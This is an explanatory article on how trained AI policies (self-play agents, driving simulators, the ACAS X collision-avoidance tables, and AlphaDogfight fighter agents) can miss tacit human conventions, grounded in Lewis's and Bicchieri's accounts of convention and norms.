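# Learned policies that ignore tacit human conventions in shared environments

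## What a tacit convention is and how a trained agent can miss it

People who share a road, a runway or a workplace coordinate partly through written rules and partly through conventions. A convention is a regular way of acting that people follow because they expect others to follow it, even though another way would have worked as well. Many conventions are tacit, meaning that nobody has written them down and they show only in what people do and how they react when someone breaks them. Computer systems that drive cars, advise pilots or do office work are new to these settings. They have usually learned their tasks from a score or from recordings of people, and they can do those tasks well and still break the conventions around them.

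Two cars approach each other on a residential street where parked cars on both sides leave room for only one to pass at a time. Whether each driver should go or wait depends on what the other does. If both wait, nobody moves, and if both go, they meet in the middle. The driver nearer the gap keeps her speed because she expects the other to wait. He waits because he expects her to come through and supposes that she is counting on him to wait.

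At a road bottleneck, drivers show who means to go first almost exclusively by implicit means, through how they move their cars, according to *Interaction at the Bottleneck*, a traffic observation from the Technical University of Munich. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* reports that the driver who ends up going first accelerates and drifts toward the centre of the road, while the other brakes, stops or pulls to the side. Doug Dahl, an American traffic-safety official who writes a newspaper column, reports that the driver who reaches the bottleneck second often yields to the one already in it, and that when nobody can tell who was first, sometimes the nicer driver finds a space and gets out of the way. In 1News' *No room to pass* (2025), New Zealand's transport agency concedes that neither the Road Code nor the Land Transport Act gives a definitive answer on who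 goes first, and says that "mutual courtesy and safety are expected".

### Lewis's account of convention

How people can coordinate like this without ever having agreed to is the question that the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), set out to answer. He starts from what he calls a coordination problem. Two or more people each choose an action, the outcome depends on all the choices together, their interests mostly coincide, and more than one combination of choices would suit them. In the simplest case two agents, A and B, each choose left or right. Each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they do not (A's payoff stands first):

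| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A policy is the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does; here it is no more than the choice of a side. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, since an agent that moved to the right alone would drop from 1 to 0. Both choosing right is another, for the same reason, and it is exactly as good. (There is a third, in which each agent tosses a fair coin, but it yields only a half on average, because the coins disagree half the time.)

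Which side A should take in the table depends on what A expects B to do. If A thinks that B will go left with probability *p*, then left is worth *p* to A and right is worth 1 − *p*, so left is better whenever *p* is above one half. The threshold changes with the payoffs. In another of Lewis's examples, both agents get 3 if they both take the first action and 1 if they both take the second. If A takes the first action and B the second, both get −26; if A takes the second and B the first, both get 0. Now let *p* be the probability A assigns to B taking the first action. The first action is better for A only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) exceeds 1 − *p*, which means that *p* must be above 0.9. If A is only 80 per cent sure that B will take the first action, A should still take the second, although both would do better if both took the first. So where a mismatch does serious harm, as it does between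 cars, people need to be very sure what others will do, and a newcomer whose behaviour is hard to predict can spoil a good arrangement merely by making the others less sure.

On the street with the parked cars, the two drivers have to do different things, but for Lewis, whether people need to act alike or differently depends on how their choices are described. In his example, a telephone call cuts out. The two people need to choose differently if the options are "call back" and "wait", but they need to choose the same option if the options are "call back if you made the original call" and "call back if you did not". The drivers' choices can likewise be described as "go if you reached the gap first" and "go if you reached it second". If both drivers follow the same policy, one goes through and the other follows. If their policies differ, both go or both stand still. Each driver would slightly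 prefer to be the one who goes, which Lewis allows for as long as people's shared interests outweigh their conflicting ones.

People can form the expectations behind a convention by talking and agreeing or, failing that, by trying a solution that stands out to everyone. Mostly, though, they rely on precedent. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls without warning after three minutes, and residents soon got into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. New residents heard about the habit from others or picked it up through experience. The called party, or even the older of the two, could have rung back instead with only slight inconvenience. But once enough people followed the habit, everyone had reason to expect others to follow it, and so had reason to keep following it themselves.

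Lewis calls that loop a convention. On his first definition, a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do. They must prefer this because the situation is a coordination problem, in which anyone who departed from the common practice alone would do worse. His fuller definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), adds two conditions. All this must be common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), and there must be another regularity that everyone would prefer to follow if nearly everyone else did. The second condition captures the arbitrariness of conventions.

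Philosophers have since disputed nearly every part of Lewis's definition, and two of their objections bear on machines. Margaret Gilbert points out that there may be a convention of sending a thank-you note after a dinner party even where few guests still send one, so requiring near-universal conformity seems too strict. Lewis's final wording allows exceptions, though perhaps not that many. Tyler Burge objects to the requirement that people know of an alternative. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, because they could have learned another just as easily. Burge seems to be right, and this matters for any system that learns by trial and error, because training that doesn't draw on local history may well find an alternative that nobody there has thought of.

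Lewis also writes that people follow conventions, in language and much else, that they never agreed on and could not put into words. Watching people does not by itself reveal which convention they follow. Suppose that yesterday I called you, the line went dead, and I called back. Today you call me and the line goes dead again. Yesterday's precedent could mean that I should call back, because I did last time, or that you should, because the original caller did. In principle, it fits any number of other rules too. People get by because they tend to notice the same analogies and because further cases rule out the wrong ones. A learning system may not notice the analogies that people do.

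### Social norms and written rules

People mostly keep to a convention without enforcement, because anyone who departs from it ends up worse off. A social norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to act, usually backed by disapproval of those who break it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes the two in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that they may face a sanction for breaking it, meaning a penalty such as a honk, a complaint or exclusion from the group.

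The second condition is there because conventions solve problems in which people already want to coordinate, while norms deal with problems in which a person could gain by letting the others down. Nobody is tempted to drive on the left among people who drive on the right, but someone who cuts a cake when nobody is looking may be tempted by the larger slice, however firmly they expect others to cut fairly. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) says that following a convention serves both the individual and the community, while following a norm may require the individual to give something up.

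A convention also exists only as long as people follow it, whereas a norm can exist while hardly anyone acts on it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described. They knew they were expected to return favours and share a catch, so they mended their roofs at night and hunted alone to keep those duties from applying. She also argues that people mostly follow norms without deliberating, as default rules triggered by cues in a situation. A person can therefore know a norm and still not act on it because they have mistaken the situation for one of another kind. This makes outward behaviour a poor guide to which norms people hold, and *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) extends the point to groups of language models.

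A written rule differs from a convention or a norm in that some authority has put it into words, and laws also carry formal penalties. The three differ in how they exist and who enforces them, so the same practice can be all three at once. The standard example is driving on the right, which the state has written into law. Lewis considers the objection that Americans do it because the highway patrol would otherwise catch them, and replies that the police make no important difference. If he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would drive there too, whatever the police did. The penalty is superfluous when it agrees with the convention, and the danger of a head-on collision outweighs it when it does not. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) instead use the side of the road to illustrate a social norm that formal law sometimes represents. Bicchieri's account allows both descriptions, because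 a convention can grow into a norm when breaking it endangers others. When a trader on an exchange floor uses the wrong hand signal, only the trader loses, but a driver who ignores the rules of the road endangers other people, who then come to demand conformity and blame those who don't conform.

A written rule often covers only part of a practice. *Using the road*, a section of Britain's Highway Code, tells drivers to give way to oncoming vehicles before passing parked vehicles on their own side. This settles who goes first when cars are parked on only one side of the street. Kitsap Daily News' *How to navigate narrow neighborhood streets* describes an American law with the same effect, then calls the case of cars parked on both sides the trickier question. The written rules don't settle that case, so drivers rely on custom.

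Drivers' habits can also differ from the written rules. Another section of the Highway Code, *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, tells drivers to flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, and never to take a flash as an invitation to proceed. The warning would be pointless if drivers did not use the flash as an invitation. The situation is common enough to come up in driving tests. Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* (2021) discusses a car that flashed its lights at a learner on a winding residential road with vehicles parked on both sides. An automated car that followed only the written rules might stay put while the driver who flashed waits for it to go. But one that took every flash as an invitation would sometimes drive into danger, which is presumably why the warning exists.

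### How agents learn, and what they can miss

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a reward, a number that depends on the situation and on what the agents do. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over time. Imitation learning instead trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the recording lists situations and the action a person took in each, and training makes the policy more likely to take those actions in those situations.

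In self-play, copies of the learning agent act as the other agents in the environment during training. Cross-play is a test that pairs agents that did not train together. In the left-right game, one run of self-play may end with both copies choosing left, and another with both choosing right. Each pair earns the full reward of 1 at every meeting. If an agent from the first run meets one from the second, both get 0, although neither has become worse at what it learned. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, call two conventions incompatible when mixing them in this way no longer gives an equilibrium. They say that an agent joining a group of people has to find the best response to the convention those people already follow, so learning a different equilibrium of the same game is not enough.

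A trained agent can miss a tacit convention in four ways. Training may settle on a different equilibrium, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's example of cars that learn in simulation not to crash into each other but drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they later enter. Engineers may optimise a system for an objective that omits the convention, so that an aircraft system recommends a manoeuvre that is safe and efficient by that objective but that no nearby pilot expects. A policy that imitates people may copy their actions without learning what determines them, and pull into a gap at the usual moment even though the oncoming driver has not slowed down. A language-model agent, which uses a large language model to choose actions as well as words, may state a norm correctly when asked but fail to apply it when the situation calls for it.

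## Self-play agents that settle on conventions of their own

In self-play, an agent trains only with copies of itself, so it is rewarded for whatever works with them. Where several conventions would work equally well, the reward does not favour the one that people use. Self-play is good at getting the copies to settle on the same convention, but chance can determine which one.

### How training picks a side

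Suppose that an agent in the left-right game and its copy both start out choosing right with probability 0.51, because of the random numbers used to initialise their neural network. Going right then earns 0.51 on average and going left earns 0.49, so training makes right a little more likely. Because the partner is a copy, it also goes right more often, which increases the reward for going right. By the time the probability has reached 0.6, the difference between the two sides has grown from 0.02 to 0.2. Training continues until both copies always go right and each scores 1.0. If the network had started at 0.49, the same process would have led both copies to always go left, and they would also have scored 1.0.

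Among people who all keep right, an agent scores 1.0 if its training run ended on the right and 0 if it ended on the left. When half the runs end on each side, the average is 0.5, which an agent could also get by choosing a side at random at every meeting. The training score is 1.0 in every run, so it can't be used to detect this problem.

Most real settings involve many conventions at once. If there are five conventions with two options each, and training settles each one independently with even odds, a run matches people on all five with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. A typical run matches them on two or three. The odds get worse when each convention has more than two options. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents in which a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, using any of 20 symbols. Any three different symbols can stand for the landmarks, so there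 are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Speakers and listeners from separate runs could not communicate.

The same researchers found the left-right split in a small traffic simulation. Ten agents moved around a grid, each seeing only what was nearby. An agent earned 1 for reaching a destination, lost 5 for hitting another agent and lost 0.1 for hitting a wall. Over 20 training runs, two conventions appeared: in some runs the agents kept to the left of the road, and in others they kept to the right. An agent that joined nine agents from a run with the other convention earned less than it had with its own group. (Their remedy, observationally augmented self-play, adds a few recorded actions of the group that the agent will join.)

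Training is not always equally likely to settle on either convention. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which training reaches that equilibrium. In the left-right game, the two basins are the same size and meet at one half. Suppose instead that matching on the right gives a reward of 1.1, while matching on the left still gives 1. If the partner goes left with probability *p*, the expected reward is *p* for going left and 1.1(1 − *p*) for going right. Left is better only if *p* is above 1.1/2.1, so a learner moves to the left only when its partner already goes left more than about 52 per cent of the time.

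If starting policies were spread evenly over the whole range, about 48 per cent of runs would end on the left, although both agents would get more reward on the right. But a new network often starts with nearly even odds of choosing either side, and from even odds this learner moves to the right. A ten per cent difference in reward can therefore decide almost every run. That helps if the simulator happens to favour the convention that people follow. If some quirk of the simulator favours the other convention, almost every run will produce agents that don't follow the human one.

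Self-play may also rarely find a convention even when it is better for everyone. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of the Stag Hunt, two agents on a grid can each collect plants worth 1, or step on a stag at the same moment and get 5 each. An agent that reaches the stag alone gets nothing. Early in training, the agents are bad at arriving together, so hunting earns little reward and both learn to collect plants. No run of ordinary self-play led to joint hunting. The researchers got agents to hunt only by making plants worthless and giving a small reward for reaching the stag alone. People who had learned to hunt together would therefore be following a convention that self-play in this game almost never finds.

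### Why two-player zero-sum games escape the problem

Self-play has produced agents that beat the best human players at chess and Go without learning from human games. These are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The left-right game becomes zero-sum if A wins a point from B when they match and loses a point to B when they differ. If A favours either side, B can gain by choosing the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin. A then averages zero points whatever B does, so A's score doesn't suffer if B follows a convention that A never learned.

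In a two-player zero-sum game, let *v* be the most that A can guarantee itself on average, whatever B does. In any equilibrium, A's policy guarantees A at least *v*, and B's policy holds A to at most *v*. So if A takes its policy from one equilibrium and B from another, A still averages exactly *v*, and neither side does worse than if both had used the same equilibrium. If B is a person who makes mistakes, A averages *v* or more. In a coordination game, by contrast, an unexpected move by the partner usually leaves both players worse off.

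The argument does not hold for games with three or more players, even if their gains and losses still add up to zero. Two players can gain by working together against a third, which requires them to coordinate.

### DORA: superhuman against one opponent, average among six

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send each other messages. Suppose two players want to drive a third out of a province. They succeed if either one attacks and the other supports that attack. But a support order has to name the exact attack it supports, so they fail if both attack or both offer support. The drivers at the bottleneck face much the same problem.

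In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play no-press Diplomacy without human data. On each turn, one neural network proposes moves for every player, and a second estimates how good the resulting positions would be. The program computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed moves, plays it, and trains both networks on the result. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible moves in a turn, few of them good, so the program also tries small variations on its best moves and keeps those that do better.

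The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria. The five human players all ranked in the top 30 on a popular Diplomacy website, one of them first, and could practise against DORA as much as they liked beforehand. Over 26 games DORA scored 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. Although DORA was strong enough to beat these players, it was still some way from a true equilibrium, so the guarantee for zero-sum games did not strictly apply. An agent that the researchers trained solely to beat DORA won about 86 per cent of its games, even when DORA searched for extra moves during play.

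For the seven-player game, the researchers trained DORA again from scratch. They tested one copy of DORA among six copies of another agent, and one copy of the other agent among six copies of DORA. The other agents included DipNet, which imitates human games, and SearchBot, which combines what it learned from human games with a search one move ahead. Seven equally good players would score 14.3 per cent each.

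| The single agent | The other six | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA plays well within an equilibrium very different from the one that people play. A lone SearchBot almost never won anything among six DORAs, so DORA isn't simply a weak player. But a lone DORA scored slightly below average among six SearchBots, which a simply stronger player should have beaten. Among the DipNets, DORA did better than average but less than half as well as SearchBot did. I think the last two rows of the table are the best evidence for the conclusion, because they compare two runs that used the same method and differed only in their random seed. Each did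 badly among copies of the other, which a difference in skill is unlikely to explain.

The seven-player tests included no people, so SearchBot and DipNet stand in for human players. Both learned from human games, but neither plays exactly as a person would.

Where training starts also affects which equilibrium it reaches. Bakhtin and colleagues started another agent with networks trained on human games, and kept the network that proposed its moves fixed during self-play. Among six SearchBots, this agent scored 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4 per cent after 300,000, so further self-play had made it perform worse among human-like players. Among six DORAs it scored 3.2 per cent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes the same weakness in an earlier self-play agent, which grew stronger among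 other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people. The paper's own method instead pulls training toward a policy that imitates people.

This problem does not arise in some games with many players. Self-play from scratch has worked in six-player poker, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, but poker players are not supposed to team up.

### Road rules that emerged without human data

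*Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) makes the best case for leaving conventions to self-play. It proposes that engineers could build simulations in which road rules emerge because they keep traffic moving, instead of writing the rules into self-driving cars. The simulated cars gained 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 point for hitting something or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for jerky driving and slow progress. The reward had no terms for lanes, signals or right of way.

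Seven familiar driving behaviours emerged. The cars stopped at traffic signals and kept to lanes. At a junction, the car that arrived first left first about 85 per cent of the time. The cars could send a one-bit message to the car behind, as a stand-in for a turn signal, and they came to use it to indicate where they were heading. On a highway, faster and slower cars used separate lanes. The cars slowed down for pedestrians at crosswalks, and they kept a safe braking distance 98.45 per cent of the time, compared with 99.56 per cent for cars in recordings of human traffic.

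Sensor noise and traffic density were the features of the simulation that mattered most. The researchers created noise by discarding a random share of each car's distance readings. A car that sees everything can cross safely on red when nobody is coming, but a car with unreliable sensors has more use for the signal because it helps predict what the others will do. Lanes also became more consistent when the cars lost 25 or 50 per cent of their readings, although training went badly at 75 per cent. A car on its own had no reason to obey a signal, and when there were few cars, they circled the junction as if it were a roundabout. With eight cars, they crossed it in two lanes on the right-hand side of the road.

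However, the cars saw each signal as one of three numbers, not as a colour, so the researchers had to watch every trained policy drive to work out which number meant red, which yellow and which green. There are six ways to match three numbers to three colours, and if each were equally likely to emerge from training, only one run in six would end up with the code that local drivers use. An engineer who knows about the mismatch can relabel the signals afterwards, as Pal and colleagues did for their charts, but nobody can do that for a tacit convention they have not noticed.

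The choice of highway lanes was similarly arbitrary. The faster cars settled on the right, whereas countries that drive on the right generally leave the left lane for faster traffic. All traffic on the simulated highway went the same way, so either arrangement would have worked.

Some of the seven behaviours are hardly conventions. Keeping a safe braking distance benefits a driver whatever other drivers expect, and so does slowing down for a pedestrian when a driver loses a point for hitting one. Self-play should find such behaviours in every run. First come, first served is a less clear case, because it keeps the average wait short, but giving priority to the car on the right can also settle who goes first. The experiments show that self-play can produce useful and orderly traffic, but not that the agents could drive among people, because every car in a simulation used the same network and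 no human drivers took part. Pal and colleagues also did not report pairing cars from different runs.

### Newer tests with unfamiliar partners

Six years later, a self-play driving policy learned to handle junctions in an orderly way, seemingly without relying on the road markings. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained it on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it in a real car. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if both kept their speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 encounters.

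The reward did not penalise crossing a stop line, because the researchers wanted cars to stop there only when they had to give way. The same policy controlled both cars, so they could settle who went first by some other convention. A human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, but when the policy drives with its copies, that car does not wait more than half the time. This mismatch need not cause a crash, since the policy also reacts to the other car. The contrast with the signals in Pal and colleagues' simulation may arise because the Tartu policy received exact positions and speeds for nearby vehicles, and cars that can see each other perfectly have less use for a marking.

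The Tartu policy could also get stuck among cars that did not share its habits. In CARLA, a driving simulator with its own rule-driven cars, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars then braked, and neither did anything to clear the way. Sisask and colleagues write that the policy relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested a driving policy in familiar and unfamiliar traffic. They trained it on the equivalent of about 63 years of self-play, rewarding it only for reaching its destination without hitting anything or leaving the road. Among copies of itself, it collided in 1.0 per cent of test scenarios. In human replay, where the other road users follow recorded human trajectories and do not react, it collided in 2.7 per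 cent and was at fault in 2.1 per cent. It sometimes drove through narrow gaps.

Part of that increase has nothing to do with conventions, because a replayed car cannot brake to avoid a collision. But the original policy's driving must account for some of the increase, because the at-fault rate fell to 0.7 per cent when the researchers added half an hour of human driving data, a method they call spiced self-play.

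Cooperative games give similar results. *ConventionPlay* (2026) finds that a population of trained policies falls into distinct clusters, and that policies work together only within their own cluster. In the cooking game Overcooked, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that an agent's score fell by about 52 points, to 11.5, when it was paired with competent scripted cooks that did not share its habits. In the card game Hanabi, people and trained agents share many conventions, but *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) found that people also use hints about one card to point to another, which none of the agents learned to do.

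One recent driving experiment found no incompatibility between policies from separate self-play runs. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted a policy that imitated drivers in Singapore to Boston through self-play on Boston's map. They ran the adaptation five times with different random seeds. In one comparison, the resulting policies reached their destinations 88.5 per cent of the time when driving with copies of themselves and 88.2 per cent of the time when driving with policies from the other runs.

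These runs had much less room to diverge than DORA's. All five started from the same imitation policy, and training kept pulling them back toward it, so they probably began in the same basin of attraction. The map also included the direction of traffic. Before the adaptation, the Singapore policy kept left in Boston and caused a head-on collision in one test; afterwards the cars kept right. In a separate experiment with Singapore as the target city, the researchers trained agents from scratch without the imitation policy. These agents reached their destinations almost every time but drove less like people.

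Cross-play between runs also cannot reveal a habit that all the runs share but local drivers lack. Wang and colleagues say that local driving culture and social conventions are hard to capture from a map alone.

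## Aircraft systems optimised for a cost that leaves out what pilots expect

Self-play can settle on a convention by chance. When engineers instead compute the best behaviour directly from a model of the situation and a list of costs, the same inputs always give the same behaviour, and that behaviour reflects only what the engineers included.

### How ACAS X works out its advice

Regulators require airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off when a collision looks likely within the next minute or so. TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines, works out whether climbing or descending would put more height between them, and gives the mildest instruction in that direction that keeps them far enough apart. Many more rules deal with special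 cases, and changing one can have effects that are hard to predict. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that the latest version took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

The planned successor, ACAS X, takes its advice mainly from a large table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. Its designers specify the probability and cost of each instruction's possible outcomes, and the computer uses dynamic programming to find the instructions with the lowest expected cost, rather than learning by trial as a self-play agent does.

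*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. In the version for airliners, the state consists of five quantities: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time left until they are too close horizontally, and the last instruction, or advisory, that the system gave. At each step, the system can give an advisory or give none. A probability model accounts for the possibility that the other aircraft changes its vertical speed or that the pilot takes a while to respond. A near collision has a large cost, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a smaller one.

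The computer starts from the moment when no time is left, when the cost depends only on whether the aircraft are too close, and works backwards. One step earlier, the expected cost of giving advisory *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that state *s′* comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best advisory in that state. The sum is over all possible next states. The computer stores *Q* for every state and advisory, then moves back another step. In flight, ACAS X looks up these costs once a second and gives the advisory with the lowest cost. Because its sensors are not exact, it averages the costs over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by how likely each one is.

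An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce advice that pilots dislike. Suppose that a near collision costs 10,000 and any advisory costs 1. Another aircraft is above and descending. The chance of a near collision is 0.10 per cent if the pilot climbs through its altitude and 0.12 per cent if the pilot descends. The expected costs are 11 and 13, so the system advises the pilot to climb towards the other aircraft, which lowers the chance of a near collision by only 2 in 10,000. An extra cost of 5 for crossing altitudes would raise the cost of climbing to 16, and the system would advise descending instead. But if descending carried a 1 per cent chance of a near collision, it would cost 101, and the system would still advise the climb. The extra cost therefore discourages a kind of advice without ruling it out, and the designers have to decide how much extra risk to accept to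 avoid that advice.

Costs in the table can depend only on what the state includes. The state includes the last advisory, so the designers can penalise reversing it. They cannot directly penalise an advisory that contradicts the altitude assigned by air traffic control, because the state omits that altitude.

### Nine versions in fifteen months

The designers first optimised ACAS X to increase safety and reduce alerts. Over the next fifteen months, according to Holland and colleagues, the team produced nine versions to make the system suit pilots and air traffic control as well. The team tested each version on more than 100,000 encounters recorded around busy airports, and required it to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

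The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more instructions to climb or descend. These are the most disruptive alerts, because the pilot has to act and leave the current altitude. An instruction to level off usually disrupts less, because the pilot was often about to level off anyway. The designers raised the general cost of alerting and added a term to the cost function that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the aircraft's current one.

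| | Early versions against TCAS | Change | Ninth version against TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More, in the first three versions | Higher cost for alerts, and a new cost for departing from the current vertical speed | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many, in the first version | Higher cost for a reversal, and an infinite cost for any further one | 68% fewer (65% in the paper's summary table) |
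| Altitude crossings | 54% more, in the first version | Tuning to allow them only in encounters that meet set criteria | 53% fewer |

In a reversal, the system tells a pilot who has just started to climb to descend instead, or the other way round. Pilots find this confusing and may be reluctant to comply. In one encounter, the first version gave ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. In an altitude crossing, the system directs the pilot towards the other aircraft's altitude, so pilots may think the instruction is a mistake. It can also contradict air traffic control, which does not usually have aircraft cross altitudes when they are close horizontally.

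Such doubts can affect safety, because the advice often works only if both crews follow it. When two aircraft approach at the same altitude, one should go up and the other down, and it may not matter which. This is the kind of coordination problem Lewis described. If both aircraft carry TCAS or ACAS X, the systems solve it over a data link. The system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address selects a direction first and sends the other a message not to climb, or not to descend. Engineers wrote this convention down, but the pilots still have to act on it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one had followed an air traffic control instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory.

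In simulation, the ninth version of ACAS X had a 59 per cent lower collision risk than TCAS, measured by near collisions. Holland and colleagues also report fewer alerts overall, with a reduction of 59 per cent in their abstract and 50 per cent in their text. ACAS X did worse on one measure, strengthening its advisories 6 per cent more often than TCAS. It tends to start with a mild instruction and strengthen it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a strong one and then weakens it.

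The early versions accounted for some of what pilots cared about. They included a cost for reversals, though it was too low, but no cost for departing from the current vertical speed. The designers had unusually good help in finding these faults. Pilots had raised concerns about reversals and crossings during the development of TCAS, and the team could compare the new system with TCAS. They also examined hundreds of encounters one by one. Designers of a system with no predecessor would have much less help finding such faults.

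Once the designers knew what was wrong, however, the cost function let them fix it fairly quickly. Hand-written rules had not guaranteed a good fit with normal practice either. More than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts occurred during normal operations, and about half of all alerts came when pilots were keeping their aircraft 500 feet apart vertically by sight, a standard procedure in the United States. In recorded encounters of this kind, the ninth version of ACAS X gave 67 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS.

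### Where ACAS X stands, and where its guidance gets stuck

According to Katz and colleagues, regulators still required TCAS as of October 2025. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe had published requirements for its intended replacement, ACAS Xa, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had issued a technical standard for manufacturers. Before that, pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, and the trial showed that it needed further changes. A version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, was still to come. TCAS will stay in service long after ACAS X arrives, so the two have to work together.

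Tuning can also make a system depend on the simulations its designers used. Earlier studies had simulated each encounter without errors in measured altitude and adjusted the result afterwards. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, included the errors in the simulation itself. The estimated chance of a near collision in encounters with horizontal turns then rose by 63 per cent for ACAS Xa but only 5.6 per cent for TCAS. He suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the older method. Even so, ACAS Xa was considerably safer than TCAS in these encounters when there were no sensor errors and pilots responded in the standard way.

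How pilots responded usually mattered more than which system they had. In one simulated encounter, both aircraft received advisories from ACAS Xa. When one pilot ignored them, the aircraft still passed 450 feet apart vertically. When that pilot obeyed but reacted slowly, the system reversed its advice just as the pilot had begun to follow it, and the aircraft nearly collided. A cost function can penalise reversals, but the system's model also has to predict how long a real pilot will take to respond.

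Stroeve found a different kind of failure in ACAS Xu, the version for remotely piloted aircraft. Besides last-minute advisories, it gives the remote pilot earlier guidance on remaining well clear of other traffic. He simulated two aircraft flying at the same speed on paths converging at 45 degrees. One strictly followed the guidance and the other kept to its course. The guidance turned the first aircraft away, its simulated pilot steered back towards the planned course as soon as the guidance allowed, and the guidance turned it away again, so it never got past the other aircraft. When both aircraft followed the guidance, they kept pushing each other aside and neither reached its destination.

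Computer scientists call this livelock, meaning that each party keeps acting but neither finishes its task. It resembles two drivers at a bottleneck who keep starting and stopping for each other. Under the rules of the air, when two aircraft converge at about the same level, the one that has the other on its right should give way. In the simulation with one aircraft following the guidance, the correct aircraft gave way, so the problem was how to complete the pass. A pilot might turn behind the other aircraft. In one run with random delays and sensor errors, the aircraft did pass behind, which added only 3.3 kilometres to its flight, but it came closer than the well-clear standard allows.

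Livelock did not occur in every encounter. When their paths crossed at 90 degrees, the aircraft got past each other after weaving left and right three times, which added 5.1 kilometres. The simulated pilot's habit of turning back early also contributed to the livelock, and a real pilot might wait longer. The published standards do not include the reward function behind ACAS Xu, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether its designers gave any weight to aircraft getting past each other.

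### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

In August 2020, the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between computer programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. The programs had learned by trial and error over a year of simulated fights. The winner, from the company Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot five rounds to none. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) describes how Heron's agent would turn straight towards its opponent, fire its gun and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

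Air Force and Navy training rules normally bar pilots from facing off directly or coming within 500 feet of each other. The rules are meant to prevent accidents, but they also make sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. Pilots need to keep some distance for safety, but the exact figure of 500 feet is partly a convention, since a slightly different distance would presumably work as well.

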